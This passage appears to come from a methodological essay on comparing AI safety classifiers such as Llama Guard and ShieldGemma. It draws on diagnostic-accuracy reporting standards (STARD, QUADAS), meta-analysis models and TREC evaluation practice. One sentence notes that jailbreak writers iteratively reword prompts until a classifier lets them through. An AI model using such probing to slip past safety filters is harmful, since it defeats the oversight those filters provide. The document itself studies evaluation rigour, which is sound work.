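In earlier work on programs that trace blood vessels in retinal images, they used such a test on more than 100 papers. They concluded that most of the papers ranked programs by figures that aren't directly comparable, although all the papers used the same test images.

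The same reasoning reveals a small discrepancy in the Llama Guard appendix. On self-harm prompts, OpenAI's service has a recall of 0.800, Azure 0.960 and Perspective 0.600. These values fit a test with 25 self-harm prompts, as 20, 24 and 15 out of 25. Llama Guard's recall of 0.885 is impossible with 25 prompts but fits 23 out of 26. The whole dataset has 89 self-harm prompts, and no number of self-harm prompts up to 89 fits all four values.

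The recalls for sexual content differ in the same way. The values for Llama Guard's four competitors are consistent with 68 prompts, while Llama Guard's own value is consistent with 74. Some systems may have returned no usable answer for a few prompts, or Inan and colleagues may have used slightly different versions of the test set. A few prompts would hardly affect the overall comparison, but the systems evidently were not all scored on exactly the same prompts.

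The software package *mlscorecheck* (2023) runs these tests. It requires the published scores, their rounding and a description of the experiment. It supports 20 scores calculated from one set of counts, but for scores averaged over several test sets it supports only accuracy, recall, specificity and balanced accuracy (the mean of recall and specificity). It therefore can't check an averaged F1, which is the headline result of many papers on safety classifiers.

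### How two reviews dealt with the problem

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of how researchers evaluate language models and their safety. They calculated no pooled effect because the studies used different benchmarks, assumptions about attackers and judge models. They also avoided comparing numbers from different papers when differences in procedure changed the quantity being measured.

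Instead, they recorded each result with the conditions needed to interpret it. For an attack, these included the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts allowed. For a defence, they recorded its robustness and its drawbacks for ordinary users. When a paper left out such details, they kept only a narrower claim, stated in words. They counted different versions of the same study as one, which avoids one form of double counting but doesn't remove scores that one study copied from another.

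Their decision is sensible for a broad review that also covers governance and research on the inner workings of models. It is weak evidence against pooling results for safety classifiers alone, since several papers test the same classifier on the same prompts and report the same metric. A narrower review could at least compare those results after checking the thresholds and data.

Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, studied a task much closer to moderation, in which language models decide which papers are relevant to a systematic review. Relevant papers are rare, and wrongly rejecting one usually does more harm than making a person read an irrelevant one. In one test with 172 relevant papers among about 4,500, a model found none of them and still had an accuracy of 96%.

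Of the 29 studies that Madeyski and colleagues examined, seven provided full confusion counts. Four more gave the class totals with recall and specificity, so readers could calculate the counts. The other 18 did neither. The sample came partly from informal searches, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

Madeyski and colleagues used the available counts to compare models by measures that the original authors hadn't used. One was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a model's verdicts and the true labels, which is zero at chance level. They also defined a weighted version in which each relevant paper counts ten times as much as an irrelevant one.

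On one dataset, a simple statistical model had a higher Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) than ChatGPT (0.347 against 0.298), but ChatGPT had a higher weighted MCC (0.511 against 0.485). ChatGPT found 82% of the relevant papers, and the simple model found 60%. ChatGPT led whenever a relevant paper counted at least seven times as much as an irrelevant one.

The original study reported recall and specificity to three decimal places, so the reconstructed true positives and true negatives could each be off by one. Madeyski and colleagues tried all 81 combinations of such errors for the two models, and ChatGPT still scored higher on the weighted measure in every one. The simple model's counts are also less reliable because they were reconstructed from recall and specificity averaged over repeated training runs, so they don't describe any actual run.

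Madeyski and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-analysis in which Kim and colleagues pooled F1, precision and recall from 33 results in 14 papers. Results can therefore be pooled without full counts. But F1 and precision depend on the share of relevant papers, so their pooled values may not apply to a review with a different share.

Test sets with only one class are also a problem, as they are for safety classifiers. Two of the 24 reviews in one benchmark contained only relevant papers, so any model that accepted at least one paper had perfect precision on them. Including these two reviews raised average precision by 0.05 and average F1 by 0.03.

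## What clinical diagnostics requires of a test report

Medical researchers have long had to combine small studies of the same test that differ in their thresholds, patients and ways of confirming the diagnosis. They developed a checklist for reporting such studies and statistical models for pooling them. In their terms, recall is sensitivity, one minus the FPR is specificity, and a threshold is a cut-off. The labels in a safety test set correspond to the reference standard, such as a biopsy.

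The blood test for D-dimer, a substance left behind when clots dissolve, helps doctors rule out a tear in the wall of the aorta. *Diagnostic test accuracy of D-dimer for acute aortic syndrome*, by Watanabe and colleagues, pooled 22 studies whose thresholds ranged from 246 to 8,700 ng/ml. The twelve studies that gave results at 500 ng/ml had a pooled sensitivity of 95.2% and a specificity of 60.4%. Other reviews that used only this threshold still reported specificities from 56% to 95%. They covered different studies, and at least one used a statistical model that assumes every study estimates the same value.

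### The STARD checklist

The Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) appeared in two dozen journals in 2003. The revised version, *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), lists 30 items that every report of a diagnostic accuracy study should include. Several of these items have a close counterpart in papers on safety classifiers.

| Item | What authors should report | Counterpart for a safety classifier |
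|---|---|---|
| 10b, 11 | the reference standard, in enough detail to repeat it, and the reason for choosing it | labelling policy, annotators, rule for settling disagreements |
| 12a | the test's thresholds, the reason for them, and whether they were set in advance | threshold and the data used to choose it |
| 12b | the same for the reference standard | treatment of labels such as "Needs Caution" |
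| 15, 16 | handling of indeterminate and missing results | refusals to classify, malformed answers |
| 19 | a diagram of the flow of participants | items left out, and why |
| 21b | other diagnoses among people without the condition | kinds of safe prompt, including those that resemble unsafe ones |
| 23 | a table of test results against the reference standard | confusion counts |
| 24 | estimates of accuracy with their precision | recall and FPR with 95% intervals |

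Under STARD, authors may lead with any metric, such as sensitivity, predictive values or the area under the ROC curve, but item 23 also requires the counts, from which readers can calculate any single-threshold measure. For a test that returns a number, authors can instead give the distribution of results in each group. A classifier paper could similarly show one histogram of scores for unsafe items and another for safe ones.

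STARD allows authors to tune a threshold on the data they report, as long as they distinguish thresholds they specified in advance from exploratory ones (item 12a). Google could have published ShieldGemma's optimal F1 under this rule, but it would have had to include the thresholds and note that it chose them using the test data.

The flow diagram shows how many people were eligible, how many took each test and how many entered the final analysis. A similar diagram would have helped readers of the Llama Guard paper, which apparently scored its systems on slightly different sets of prompts. Bossuyt and colleagues warn that accuracy in a study may not match accuracy in practice if the analysis leaves out some of the people tested.

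They also stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with how patients present and which tests they have already had. A change of setting usually changes the kind of patients as well as the share who are ill, so both rates can shift along with prevalence.

### What STARD-AI adds

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extended the list for tests that use AI. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process. Its checklist has 40 numbered items, and 18 of its items and sub-items are new or modified.

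Several additions address problems that also occur with safety classifiers. Authors should report who annotated the data and what experience they had, which software version was used, and how the data were processed. They should state whether the share of people with the condition matches the share expected in actual use, and how any outside test dataset differs from the training data. They should also disclose commercial interests, any limits on access to data and code, and whether they stored the system's outputs so that others can check them.

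*AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol for detectors of AI-written text, applies this list outside medicine. It sets thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% in advance and provides for storing logs of the detectors' responses. It records only the versions of the detectors because their commercial vendors don't disclose how they built them. It marks the items on severity of disease and alternative diagnoses as clinical and not applicable to text detectors. Both do apply to safety classifiers, since prompts differ in how harmful they are and some safe prompts are much easier than others to mistake for unsafe ones.

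A checklist does not ensure that authors supply the information. One research team filled in the STARD-AI checklist for a study using acoustic features but left blank the entries for sample size, error analysis, registration, and access to data and code. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such guidelines, lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use and notes that the guideline's effect will depend on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

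### Judging the risk of bias

A paper can report everything on the STARD list and still describe a badly designed study. Reviewers therefore use a separate tool, QUADAS, to judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results. QUADAS dates from 2003. The Cochrane Collaboration and Britain's NICE are among the bodies that recommend its second version, according to *The diagnostic test accuracy of telemedicine for detection of surgical site infection*.

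QUADAS-2 divides the assessment into four domains: patient selection, the test under study (the index test), the reference standard, and flow and timing. Reviewers answer set questions in each domain and rate the risk of bias as low, high or unclear. In the first three domains they also judge applicability, meaning how well the study's patients, test and diagnosis match the review's question.

The distinction between bias and applicability is useful for safety classifiers. A test set labeled carefully and consistently under OpenAI's policy may give an unbiased estimate of how well a classifier enforces that policy. The estimate would still have low applicability to a children's service with stricter rules. It would be wrong to call the result biased, and also wrong to pool it with results obtained under the stricter policy.

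*QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), published in February, succeeds QUADAS-2. Reviewers now begin by describing an ideal trial for their question, so that they can compare the actual studies with it. A "target condition" domain replaces the reference standard domain, and an "analysis" domain replaces flow and timing.

Reviewers using QUADAS-3 also rate each estimate separately, instead of the study as a whole. In *ShieldGemma*, for example, the optimal F1 carries a risk of bias because its thresholds were tuned on the test data. The AUPRC, computed from the same scores and labels, does not carry this risk. A single rating for the paper would be too harsh on the AUPRC or too lenient on the F1.

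One early application, *Meta-Analytic Modeling to Define Decision Thresholds for Cerebrospinal Fluid Heparin-Binding Protein*, rates overall risk as high if any domain is at high risk, and as low only if every domain is at low risk. Many studies of medical AI would be at high overall risk under this rule. *Brain Tumor Segmentation and Grading on MRI Using Deep Learning* applies a version of QUADAS for AI to 117 studies and rates half of them at high risk on external validation and only 18% at low risk.

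### How much design and tuning can inflate accuracy

To measure the effect of design flaws, researchers compare studies of the same test with and without each flaw. Their usual measure is the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of error:

DOR = (TP × TN) / (FP × FN)

A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has a DOR of 16. If a flaw triples the DOR to 48, the same test appears to have a sensitivity and specificity of about 87%.

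In an analysis of 218 test evaluations, studies that compared people known to be ill with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios (DORs) 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). DORs were 2.2 times as high (1.5 to 3.3) in studies that used different reference tests for positive and negative results. Incomplete reporting also went with higher accuracy. DORs were 1.7 times as high (1.1 to 2.5) in studies that didn't describe the criteria for the test and 1.4 times as high (1.1 to 1.7) in those that didn't describe the population.

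*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) covers 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Only one of the studies had no design deficiencies. The estimated ratio for studies of severe cases and healthy controls was 4.9, but the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the true ratio could be below one. Some effects were clearer, such as a ratio of 1.6 (1.1 to 2.2) for studies that collected data retrospectively. These are all associations across published studies, and studies with a given flaw may also differ in other ways.

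A safety test set made of blatantly harmful requests and everyday questions resembles a diagnostic study of severe cases and healthy controls. It leaves out most of the difficult prompts near the boundary, so classifiers will probably score higher on it than on real traffic. They may score lower on XSTest than on real traffic, because it includes safe prompts that look unsafe. Both sets are valid for their own purposes, but neither was drawn from the requests an ordinary service receives.

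The bias from tuning a threshold is easiest to calculate for a useless test, one that gives ill and healthy people scores from the same distribution. At any threshold its true sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%. If researchers test n people in each group and keep the threshold with the highest sum, the average excess over 100% is

(4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1) / (2n)

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n people from 2n, and no two scores are tied.

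| People in each group | Average sum of sensitivity and specificity | Equivalent rate if both are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 117% | 59% |
| 50 | 112% | 56% |
| 500 | 104% | 52% |

The threshold also varies from sample to sample. In *Data-driven methods distort optimal cutoffs*, Bhandari, Levis and colleagues (2021) studied a questionnaire for postnatal depression by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from a database of 13,255 people. In each sample, they chose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The chosen threshold ranged from 5 to 17 points in samples of 100 people and from 6 to 14 in samples of 500, so two teams using the same method on the same population could recommend quite different thresholds.

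When a safety classifier's threshold is tuned on the test data, the risk of inflated results is greatest in single categories. Tuning on the 25 or so self-harm prompts in the Llama Guard appendix, for example, would probably make a classifier look noticeably better than it is.

### Why averaging each rate separately misleads

Suppose three papers test the same classifier on similar prompts, but each uses a different threshold. The classifier distinguishes safe prompts from unsafe ones equally well in all three.

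| Paper | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 50.0% | 98.8% |
| Second | 0.5 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Third | 0.1 | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Plain average | – | 79.6% | 79.6% |

All three results have a DOR of 81 and lie on one ROC curve, but their average has a DOR of 15 and lies well below that curve. At a specificity of 79.6%, the classifier would catch 95.4% of unsafe prompts, so the average overstates its miss rate by a factor of more than four. Judged by its average, a weaker classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 85% in all three papers would appear better.

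An ROC curve of this kind bends towards the corner where both rates are high, so the plain average of points on it falls below the curve. Pooling has to account for the trade-off between the two rates.

*Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures* (Reitsma, Glas and colleagues, 2005) proposed a model for combining studies that keeps sensitivity and specificity separate. An older method reduced each study to its diagnostic odds ratio (DOR), which removed the effect of the threshold but also hid whether a test's errors were mostly missed patients or false alarms.

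Its lower level describes the chance variation within each study i, with its own true sensitivity and specificity:

TPᵢ ~ Binomial(TPᵢ + FNᵢ, sensitivityᵢ)

TNᵢ ~ Binomial(TNᵢ + FPᵢ, specificityᵢ)

Large studies therefore count for more. The upper level describes how the true rates vary between studies. It uses their log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value:

(logit sensitivityᵢ, logit specificityᵢ) ~ Normal((μ_A, μ_B), Σ)

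Σ = [σ_A², ρσ_Aσ_B; ρσ_Aσ_B, σ_B²]

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average log-odds, σ_A and σ_B measure how much each varies between studies, and ρ is their correlation. If studies differ mainly in their thresholds, ρ should be negative, because higher sensitivity comes with lower specificity.

In the example, the average log-odds convert back to 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a point on the curve. Averaging each set of log-odds separately would give the same point. But a reader who sees only the two separate ranges might expect the next paper to find both rates near 50%, or both near 99%. Including the correlation, which is −1 here, rules out both outcomes.

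### The summary curve and its limits

Rutter and Gatsonis (2001), in *A hierarchical regression approach to meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy evaluations*, start instead from an ROC curve for each study. They give study i a threshold parameter θᵢ and an accuracy parameter αᵢ, both of which vary between studies, while β sets the shape of the curve:

logit(sensitivityᵢ) = (θᵢ + αᵢ/2) × e^(−β/2)

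logit(FPRᵢ) = (θᵢ − αᵢ/2) × e^(β/2)

Raising θᵢ raises both rates, as a lower numerical threshold would. Raising αᵢ moves the rates apart, which means the test separates ill from healthy people better. In the example, β is 0 and α is 4.39 in all three papers, while θ is −2.20, 0 and 2.20.

The summary ROC curve shows the sensitivity to expect at each specificity for a study of average accuracy. If Λ is the average of αᵢ, then

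logit(sensitivity) = Λe^(−β/2) − e^(−β) × logit(specificity)

Harbord and Whiting (2009), in *metandi*, explain that this model and the bivariate one are the same model written in two ways, provided neither includes variables describing the studies. They fit it to 17 studies that used lymphangiography, an imaging method, to detect cervical cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Each study had 21 to 300 patients.

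The pooled sensitivity is 67% (95% interval 60% to 74%) and the pooled specificity is 84% (76% to 89%). Those intervals are for the averages, and individual studies vary much more. If the estimates of μ_B and σ_B are correct, the true specificity would lie between about 47% and 97% in 95% of studies. A hospital considering the method should pay more attention to that range than to the narrower interval around the average.

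On the curve, a specificity of 95% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 55%, and a specificity of 70% to about 74%. But the evidence for this trade-off is weak. The estimated correlation between the two rates is slightly positive, at 0.24, with an interval from −0.61 to 0.83, so 17 studies were too few to establish even its sign. The curve still slopes in the expected direction because the ratio σ_A/σ_B, not the correlation, determines its slope on the log-odds scale.

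According to *A Tutorial for Meta-Analysis of Diagnostic Tests for Low-Prevalence Diseases*, the bivariate model gives a summary point when studies share a threshold, and the Rutter–Gatsonis model gives a summary curve when their thresholds differ. A point pooled across different thresholds does not correspond to any particular threshold, so an operator would not know which setting produces it. The curve has the same drawback because it shows the possible pairs of rates but not the threshold that produces each pair.

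Models for several thresholds solve this by using the threshold values. If a paper reports that a classifier catches 92% of unsafe prompts at 0.3 and 75% at 0.7, then 17% of those prompts scored between the two. With enough such results, a model can estimate the distribution of scores for each class and use it to calculate sensitivity and specificity at any threshold. *Introduction to dtametaTMB* describes software that fits one such model, by Hoyer, and the two older models. Models for several thresholds could combine papers on one safety classifier if all the papers computed its score in the same way. They could not put different classifiers on one scale, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing for ShieldGemma and Llama Guard.

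Since classifier papers reuse test sets, a pooled analysis should usually include each set once, which would leave only a handful of studies for most classifiers. For such cases, Takwoingi and colleagues (2015) used simulations to compare methods. When the data can't support the bivariate model, they recommend separate random-effects models for sensitivity and specificity, or a summary curve that assumes symmetry (β = 0). Test sets with only one class, such as SimpleSafetyTests, are also a problem, because Harbord and Whiting's program stops with an error by default if any study has no ill or no healthy people.

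### How far reporting improved

Reporting improved modestly after the first STARD list. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evaluations that found a mean gain of 1.4 items (95% interval 0.7 to 2.2) on a list of 25, and they call the situation still far from optimal. They acknowledge that a list alone will not substantially improve reporting, and propose writing aids for authors and tools for reviewers and editors.

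Later studies also found large gaps in reporting. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examines 74 studies of emergency ultrasound. On average, they reported 19.7 of STARD's 30 items, and the best reported 25.8. Only five cited STARD in their methods. Raters agreed only moderately on whether an item was present, so some of the items are open to interpretation.

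Requiring authors to use the list may work better than recommending it. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* compares 39 articles in the journal *Radiology* from 2015 with 27 from 2019, when the journal required STARD. The share that stated objectives and hypotheses rose from 31% to 59%, and the share that explained how patients were sampled rose from 56% to 93%. Other items, such as eligibility criteria, hardly changed (82% to 85%). The study had no comparison journal without the requirement, so reporting might have improved anyway.

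These studies measured whether information was present, but none tested whether it made results easier to pool. Whether it does probably depends on which items authors add. Stating its hypotheses would raise a classifier paper's checklist score, but reporting confusion counts would help a meta-analyst much more.

### Where safety classifiers differ from medical tests

Disease status is usually better defined than the label "unsafe". A biopsy may miss a cancer, but the patient either has cancer or doesn't. Medical statisticians can therefore treat the true status as hidden and estimate the error rates of both the test and the reference standard. *Reproducing analyses from the Cochrane DTA handbook in MetaBayesDTA v1.0* shows that the Cochrane handbook covers this approach, called latent class meta-analysis.

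Such a model could help when annotators make mistakes under one policy, but it cannot settle a disagreement between policies, because there is no hidden fact about whether a chatbot's advice on cinnamon and diabetes is unsafe until somebody chooses the rule. Medicine differs only in degree. A diagnosis of postnatal depression also depends on agreed criteria, and STARD includes item 12b because a reference standard can need its own threshold.

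Patients also rarely try to defeat a test, but people who write jailbreaks study a classifier's refusals and change their wording until something gets through. The bivariate model assumes that a future study comes from the same distribution as past ones. That may be reasonable for the next hospital, but an attacker looks for the prompts on which the classifier is weakest. A recall of 90% pooled from ten old test sets therefore can't be relied on to hold for next month's attacks, however narrow its interval. The FPR on ordinary requests should be more stable, because people asking harmless questions have no reason to adapt.

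Safety researchers can share their test data more easily than clinics, which often can't release patients' records and so leave other researchers with only the summary in the published paper. In a contest to detect early oesophageal cancer, Jaspers and colleagues released 3,095 anonymised training images but kept more than 26,000 test images private. Keeping the test images private and allowing each team only one attempt at the final test also stopped teams from tuning their programs to the answers.

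Most safety test sets are public, and so are the weights of many classifiers. Authors could publish an identifier, a label and a score for every item without printing any harmful prompts. Readers could then recalculate the results at any threshold, apply new labels, and compare two classifiers prompt by prompt, none of which is possible from a 2×2 table. When papers share a test set, item-level data would also make many of the statistical methods for pooling summaries unnecessary. Results from private user traffic would still need those methods, because companies have the same reasons as hospitals to keep individual records confidential.

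## What information retrieval learned from shared tests and shared code

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have kept the item-level output of competing systems since the 1990s. Before then, nobody could compare results. Voorhees (2007) recalls in *TREC* that by 1990 some groups used the same test data, but there was no concerted effort to agree on data and metrics or to compare results across systems.

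The basic method behind information retrieval's shared tests dates from the 1960s, when the librarian Cyril Cleverdon and colleagues at Cranfield in England tested indexing methods on 1,400 documents and 225 requests. A Cranfield-style test collection has a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of "topics" (descriptions of what a user wants to find), and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic.

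In 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which applies this method on a large scale. The organisers send out documents and topics, and each participant returns a "run", a ranked list of documents for every topic. A typical collection has 800,000 to a million documents and 50 topics, which makes too many document-topic pairs for people to judge. NIST therefore pools the documents that each run ranks highest, usually the top 100, and its assessors judge only those. All other documents count as irrelevant.

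Pooling could penalise a later system that finds relevant documents nobody judged. In *The TREC 2002 Filtering Track Report*, Robertson and Soboroff checked how much late judgments mattered. Assessors had judged over 21,000 documents before the systems ran and judged another 42,000 afterwards. Half of the topics gained no more than about eight relevant documents, but seven topics gained over 50. System rankings based on the first judgments alone correlated with the official rankings at 0.91 or higher. Safety test sets are small enough for annotators to label every item, so they don't need pooling.

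Even with a common method, scores are comparable only within one test collection. Voorhees warns that a TREC score may be higher than last year's only because the topics were easier. The developers of SMART, a search system from Cornell University, avoided this problem by keeping a copy of each year's version and running all eight versions on all eight years' tests. The latest version scored about twice as high as the earliest. Researchers could make the same comparison with safety classifiers whose weights are public.

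### What archived runs make possible

A run file has one line per retrieved document, with the topic, the document's identifier, its score and the name of the run. A free program, trec_eval, compares this file with the judgments and calculates about 85 numbers. Because NIST keeps the runs, anyone can calculate a metric that didn't exist when the system ran, even if the system no longer works.

NIST's archive includes, for example, the 2007 results of a spam filter from the University of Waterloo. The filter caught 50,140 spam messages and missed 59, and it passed 25,060 legitimate messages and flagged 160. The published summary doesn't include F1, but readers can calculate from these counts that it was 0.998. They can also calculate that F1 would be about 0.76 if only 1% of messages were spam and the error rates stayed the same.

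Archived runs also let researchers measure progress over time and check new evaluation methods. In *Has Adhoc Retrieval Improved Since 1994?*, Armstrong, Moffat and Webber ran 17 configurations of public search systems on nine TREC collections and compared the original runs against them. They found no overall improvement between 1994 and 2005 in typical or top submissions. This differs from the SMART result, but the two studies also cover different periods. More recently, the organisers of TREC Auto-Judge released anonymised runs from 2025 so that participants could check whether automatic judges rank systems in the same order as the official results.

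A similar archive for safety classifiers would have settled the disagreement over ShieldGemma-2B's F1 scores.

### Choosing a threshold for a stated purpose

Most search systems return a ranking, but TREC's Filtering track required a yes-or-no decision on each document, as moderation does. In 2002, participants' systems processed about 800,000 news stories in date order and decided whether to show each one to a user interested in a given topic. Robertson and Soboroff observe that a good ranking method tends to do well on any metric, while a good classification method has to suit the metric in use.

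The track offered two metrics. One was a utility that gave two points for each relevant document retrieved and took away one for each irrelevant document:

T11U = 2TP − FP

If a document has probability p of being relevant, retrieving it earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 1/3. The utility therefore implies a threshold, provided the system's probabilities are calibrated. With a credit of a and a penalty of b, the threshold is b / (a + b). An operator who values catching an unsafe prompt ten times as much as avoiding a false alarm should flag any prompt whose probability of being unsafe is above 1/11, or about 9%.

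The other metric was a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

T11F = 1.25TP / (TP + FP + 0.25 × (TP + FN))

Retrieving one more document raises this score, on average, if p is above 0.8 times the current score. A system that scores 0.7 should therefore retrieve only documents with p above 0.56. Since the two metrics call for different thresholds, participants had to declare which one they had optimised each run for. The threshold was part of the system, and decisions on the test documents were final. Robertson likewise writes in *Threshold setting and performance optimization in adaptive filtering* that threshold procedures must be closely related to the evaluation measure.

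Raw utilities are hard to average, because topics with many retrieved documents dominate and one very bad topic can cancel many good ones. The track divided each topic's utility by its maximum, 2(TP + FN), replaced anything below −0.5 with −0.5, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1:

T11SU = (max(T11U / (2(TP + FN)), −0.5) + 0.5) / 1.5

The table applies these formulas to the two classifiers with almost equal F1 scores in the first section.

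| Classifier | TP, FP, FN | F1 | T11F | T11SU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90, 45, 10 | 0.766 | 0.703 | 0.783 |
| Second | 70, 13, 30 | 0.765 | 0.810 | 0.757 |
| Flags nothing | 0, 0, 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Flags everything | 100, 900, 0 | 0.182 | 0.122 | 0 |

The first classifier scores higher on utility and the second on T11F. Both results are correct, because the metrics weigh misses and false alarms differently. T11SU also gives a score of 1/3 to a system that does nothing, which is a useful baseline. Robertson and Soboroff were pleased that most adaptive systems beat that baseline in 2002.

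### Two error rates for spam

TREC's Spam track is an even closer parallel. Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview* describes tests of 53 filters on email in the order it arrived. For each message, a filter gave a verdict and a score, then received the correct label. The organisers reported the percentage of legitimate mail, or ham, that a filter flagged (hm%), which is the FPR, and the percentage of spam that it missed (sm%), which is one minus recall.

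Cormack and Lynam refused to report accuracy, because optimising it encourages thresholds that defeat the purpose of a spam filter. Losing a legitimate message usually does far more harm than letting a spam message through. They also declined to put a number on that difference in harm, and compared adding the two rates to adding a car's deaths per kilometre to its fuel consumption. For a single score based on the verdicts, they averaged the log-odds of the two rates instead:

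lam% = logit⁻¹((logit(hm%) + logit(sm%)) / 2)

In the 1,000-prompt example, with error rates of 5% and 10%, lam% is 7.1%. This metric is the diagnostic odds ratio (DOR) in another form, since the odds corresponding to lam% are 1/√DOR. Like the DOR, it doesn't show which kind of error a filter makes.

The track's organisers handled thresholds in three ways. They calculated hm%, sm% and lam% from each filter's own verdicts. From the filters' scores, they calculated the area above the ROC curve, (1 − ROCA)%, and the share of spam missed when the threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ham. They set that threshold using the test data, but applied the same rule to every filter. Ranks among the filters are in brackets below, and lower values are better for every metric.

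| Filter | hm% | sm% | lam% | (1 − ROCA)% | sm% at hm% of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijsSPAM2 | 0.38 | 1.24 | 0.69 (3) | 0.051 (1) | 3.78 (3) |
| crmSPAM2 | 0.35 | 1.08 | 0.62 (1) | 0.115 (5) | 3.46 (1) |
| dspam-toe | 0.58 | 1.88 | 1.05 (16) | 0.987 (21) | 83.68 (35) |
| 621SPAM1 | 2.20 | 1.23 | 1.65 (22) | 1.008 (22) | 4.36 (4) |

A bug made the filter 621SPAM1 fail on every message larger than 100 kilobytes, but it still came fourth at the strict operating point. dspam-toe's verdicts looked respectable, yet it would have missed 84% of spam if allowed to flag only one legitimate message in a thousand. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) notes that most people in the debate over the two rates prioritized protecting legitimate mail, but would not accept unlimited missed spam to do so.

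The organisers also varied the share of spam by removing messages at random. This should not change the error rates of a fixed classifier, but these filters kept learning during the test. When spam made up 25%, 57% and 84% of messages, the filter lbSPAM1 flagged 0.16%, 0.41% and 1.68% of ham, respectively, and missed 4.33%, 0.90% and 0.31% of spam. A moderation system retrained on recent traffic could shift in the same way, so its recall and FPR may not hold on a service with a different prevalence.

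Careful labelling mattered as much as the choice of metric. In one person's mailbox of 49,086 messages, the labels from everyday use marked 421 spam messages as legitimate. Cormack and Lynam calculated that these mistakes would have inflated the false positive rates of the best filters more than tenfold. They found the mistakes by repeatedly running filters and rechecking every message on which a filter and the label disagreed. This method can't find a labelling mistake that every filter also makes. Removing hard messages would have been easier, but Virus Bulletin's article argues that doing so biases the test, probably in the filters' favour. The same objection applies to safety test sets that leave out items on which annotators disagree.

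### Improvements that didn't add up

Shared collections did not guarantee progress. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) surveyed a decade of papers that reported better results on TREC collections. A workshop version, *Relative Significance is Insufficient* (Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues), reports that the survey covered 108 papers from two leading conferences and recorded each paper's baseline and improved score.

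Most of the papers claimed improvements, many of them statistically significant, but scores showed no upward trend from 1998 to 2008. Only three papers reported a result on the standard search tasks that beat the best automatic run from the original TREC. Many authors compared their method with a weak baseline, so they could report a gain without matching what existing systems could already do. On one collection, the free search system Terrier beat all but four of the results published after its release. Authors also split and combined 11 original collections into 83 different ones, much as classifier papers use different parts of ToxicChat.

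A gain over a weak baseline would still be useful if it could be added to a strong one. Armstrong and colleagues tested this by switching common techniques such as stemming and query expansion on and off in one search engine. The gains added up on average, but the benefit of each technique depended on which others were already on. For example, two techniques may both help a poor system find the same missing documents.

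Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) object in *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* that the survey's best-known graphs mix different conditions. The best TREC runs often used long descriptions of each topic, while many later papers used only the short title. On every collection that Kharazmi and colleagues replotted with title-only results, later papers had beaten the best TREC score more than once. The claim that search had stopped improving was therefore too strong.

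But their own experiments supported the warning about baselines. They applied six methods of diversifying search results to 71 archived runs. Significant gains over one weak run, or even several, were poor predictors of a gain over a strong one, and some strong runs got worse.

In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) repeated the survey for one collection, Robust04, when neural networks were becoming popular in search. They collected 109 papers and took each paper's highest score for mean average precision, the average of each topic's average precision.

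| Finding | Papers |
|---|---|
| Baseline below the median TREC run (0.258) | 36 (33%) |
| Best result below the median TREC run | 25 (23%) |
| Best result below a standard method with default settings | 65 (60%) |
| Best result above the best TREC run (0.333) | 6 (5.5%) |

Some of these papers aimed at speed or a new framework, so a low score wasn't always a failure. Yang and colleagues also added five neural models to a well-tuned standard method. Only DRMM improved its score significantly, from 0.303 to 0.315. The original DRMM paper had reported a gain twice as large, from 0.255 to 0.279, over a baseline near the TREC median.

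The critics were right about the baselines but too pessimistic about neural networks. Jimmy Lin, one of Yang's co-authors, withdrew his scepticism in *The neural hype, justified!* (2021), after language models such as BERT produced large gains. In his original criticism, Lin (2018) had praised fields where researchers copy a full table of earlier results into each new paper, which stops them from choosing weak baselines. Safety researchers often copy such tables too, but the copied F1 scores in *ShieldGemma* show that the practice works only if the scores were produced in the same way.

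### How stable each metric is

Metrics also differ in how often repeating an experiment would change which method scores higher. *Evaluating Evaluation Measure Stability* (Buckley and Voorhees, 2000) measured this using 21 versions of the queries for the same 50 topics. It compared pairs of retrieval methods on each version and counted how often the result went against the majority. If one method beat another on 18 versions, lost on two and tied on one, the error rate for that pair would be 2/21.

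Buckley and Voorhees found that precision among the first 30 documents had about twice the error rate of average precision, which uses the whole ranking. They recommended at least 25 queries and preferably 50. For precision among the first 10 documents, they advised using many more than 50 queries or requiring a very large difference between systems. In *The Effect of Topic Set Size on Retrieval Experiment Error* (2002), they estimated how often a different set of queries would reverse a conclusion, and found higher error rates than they had expected.

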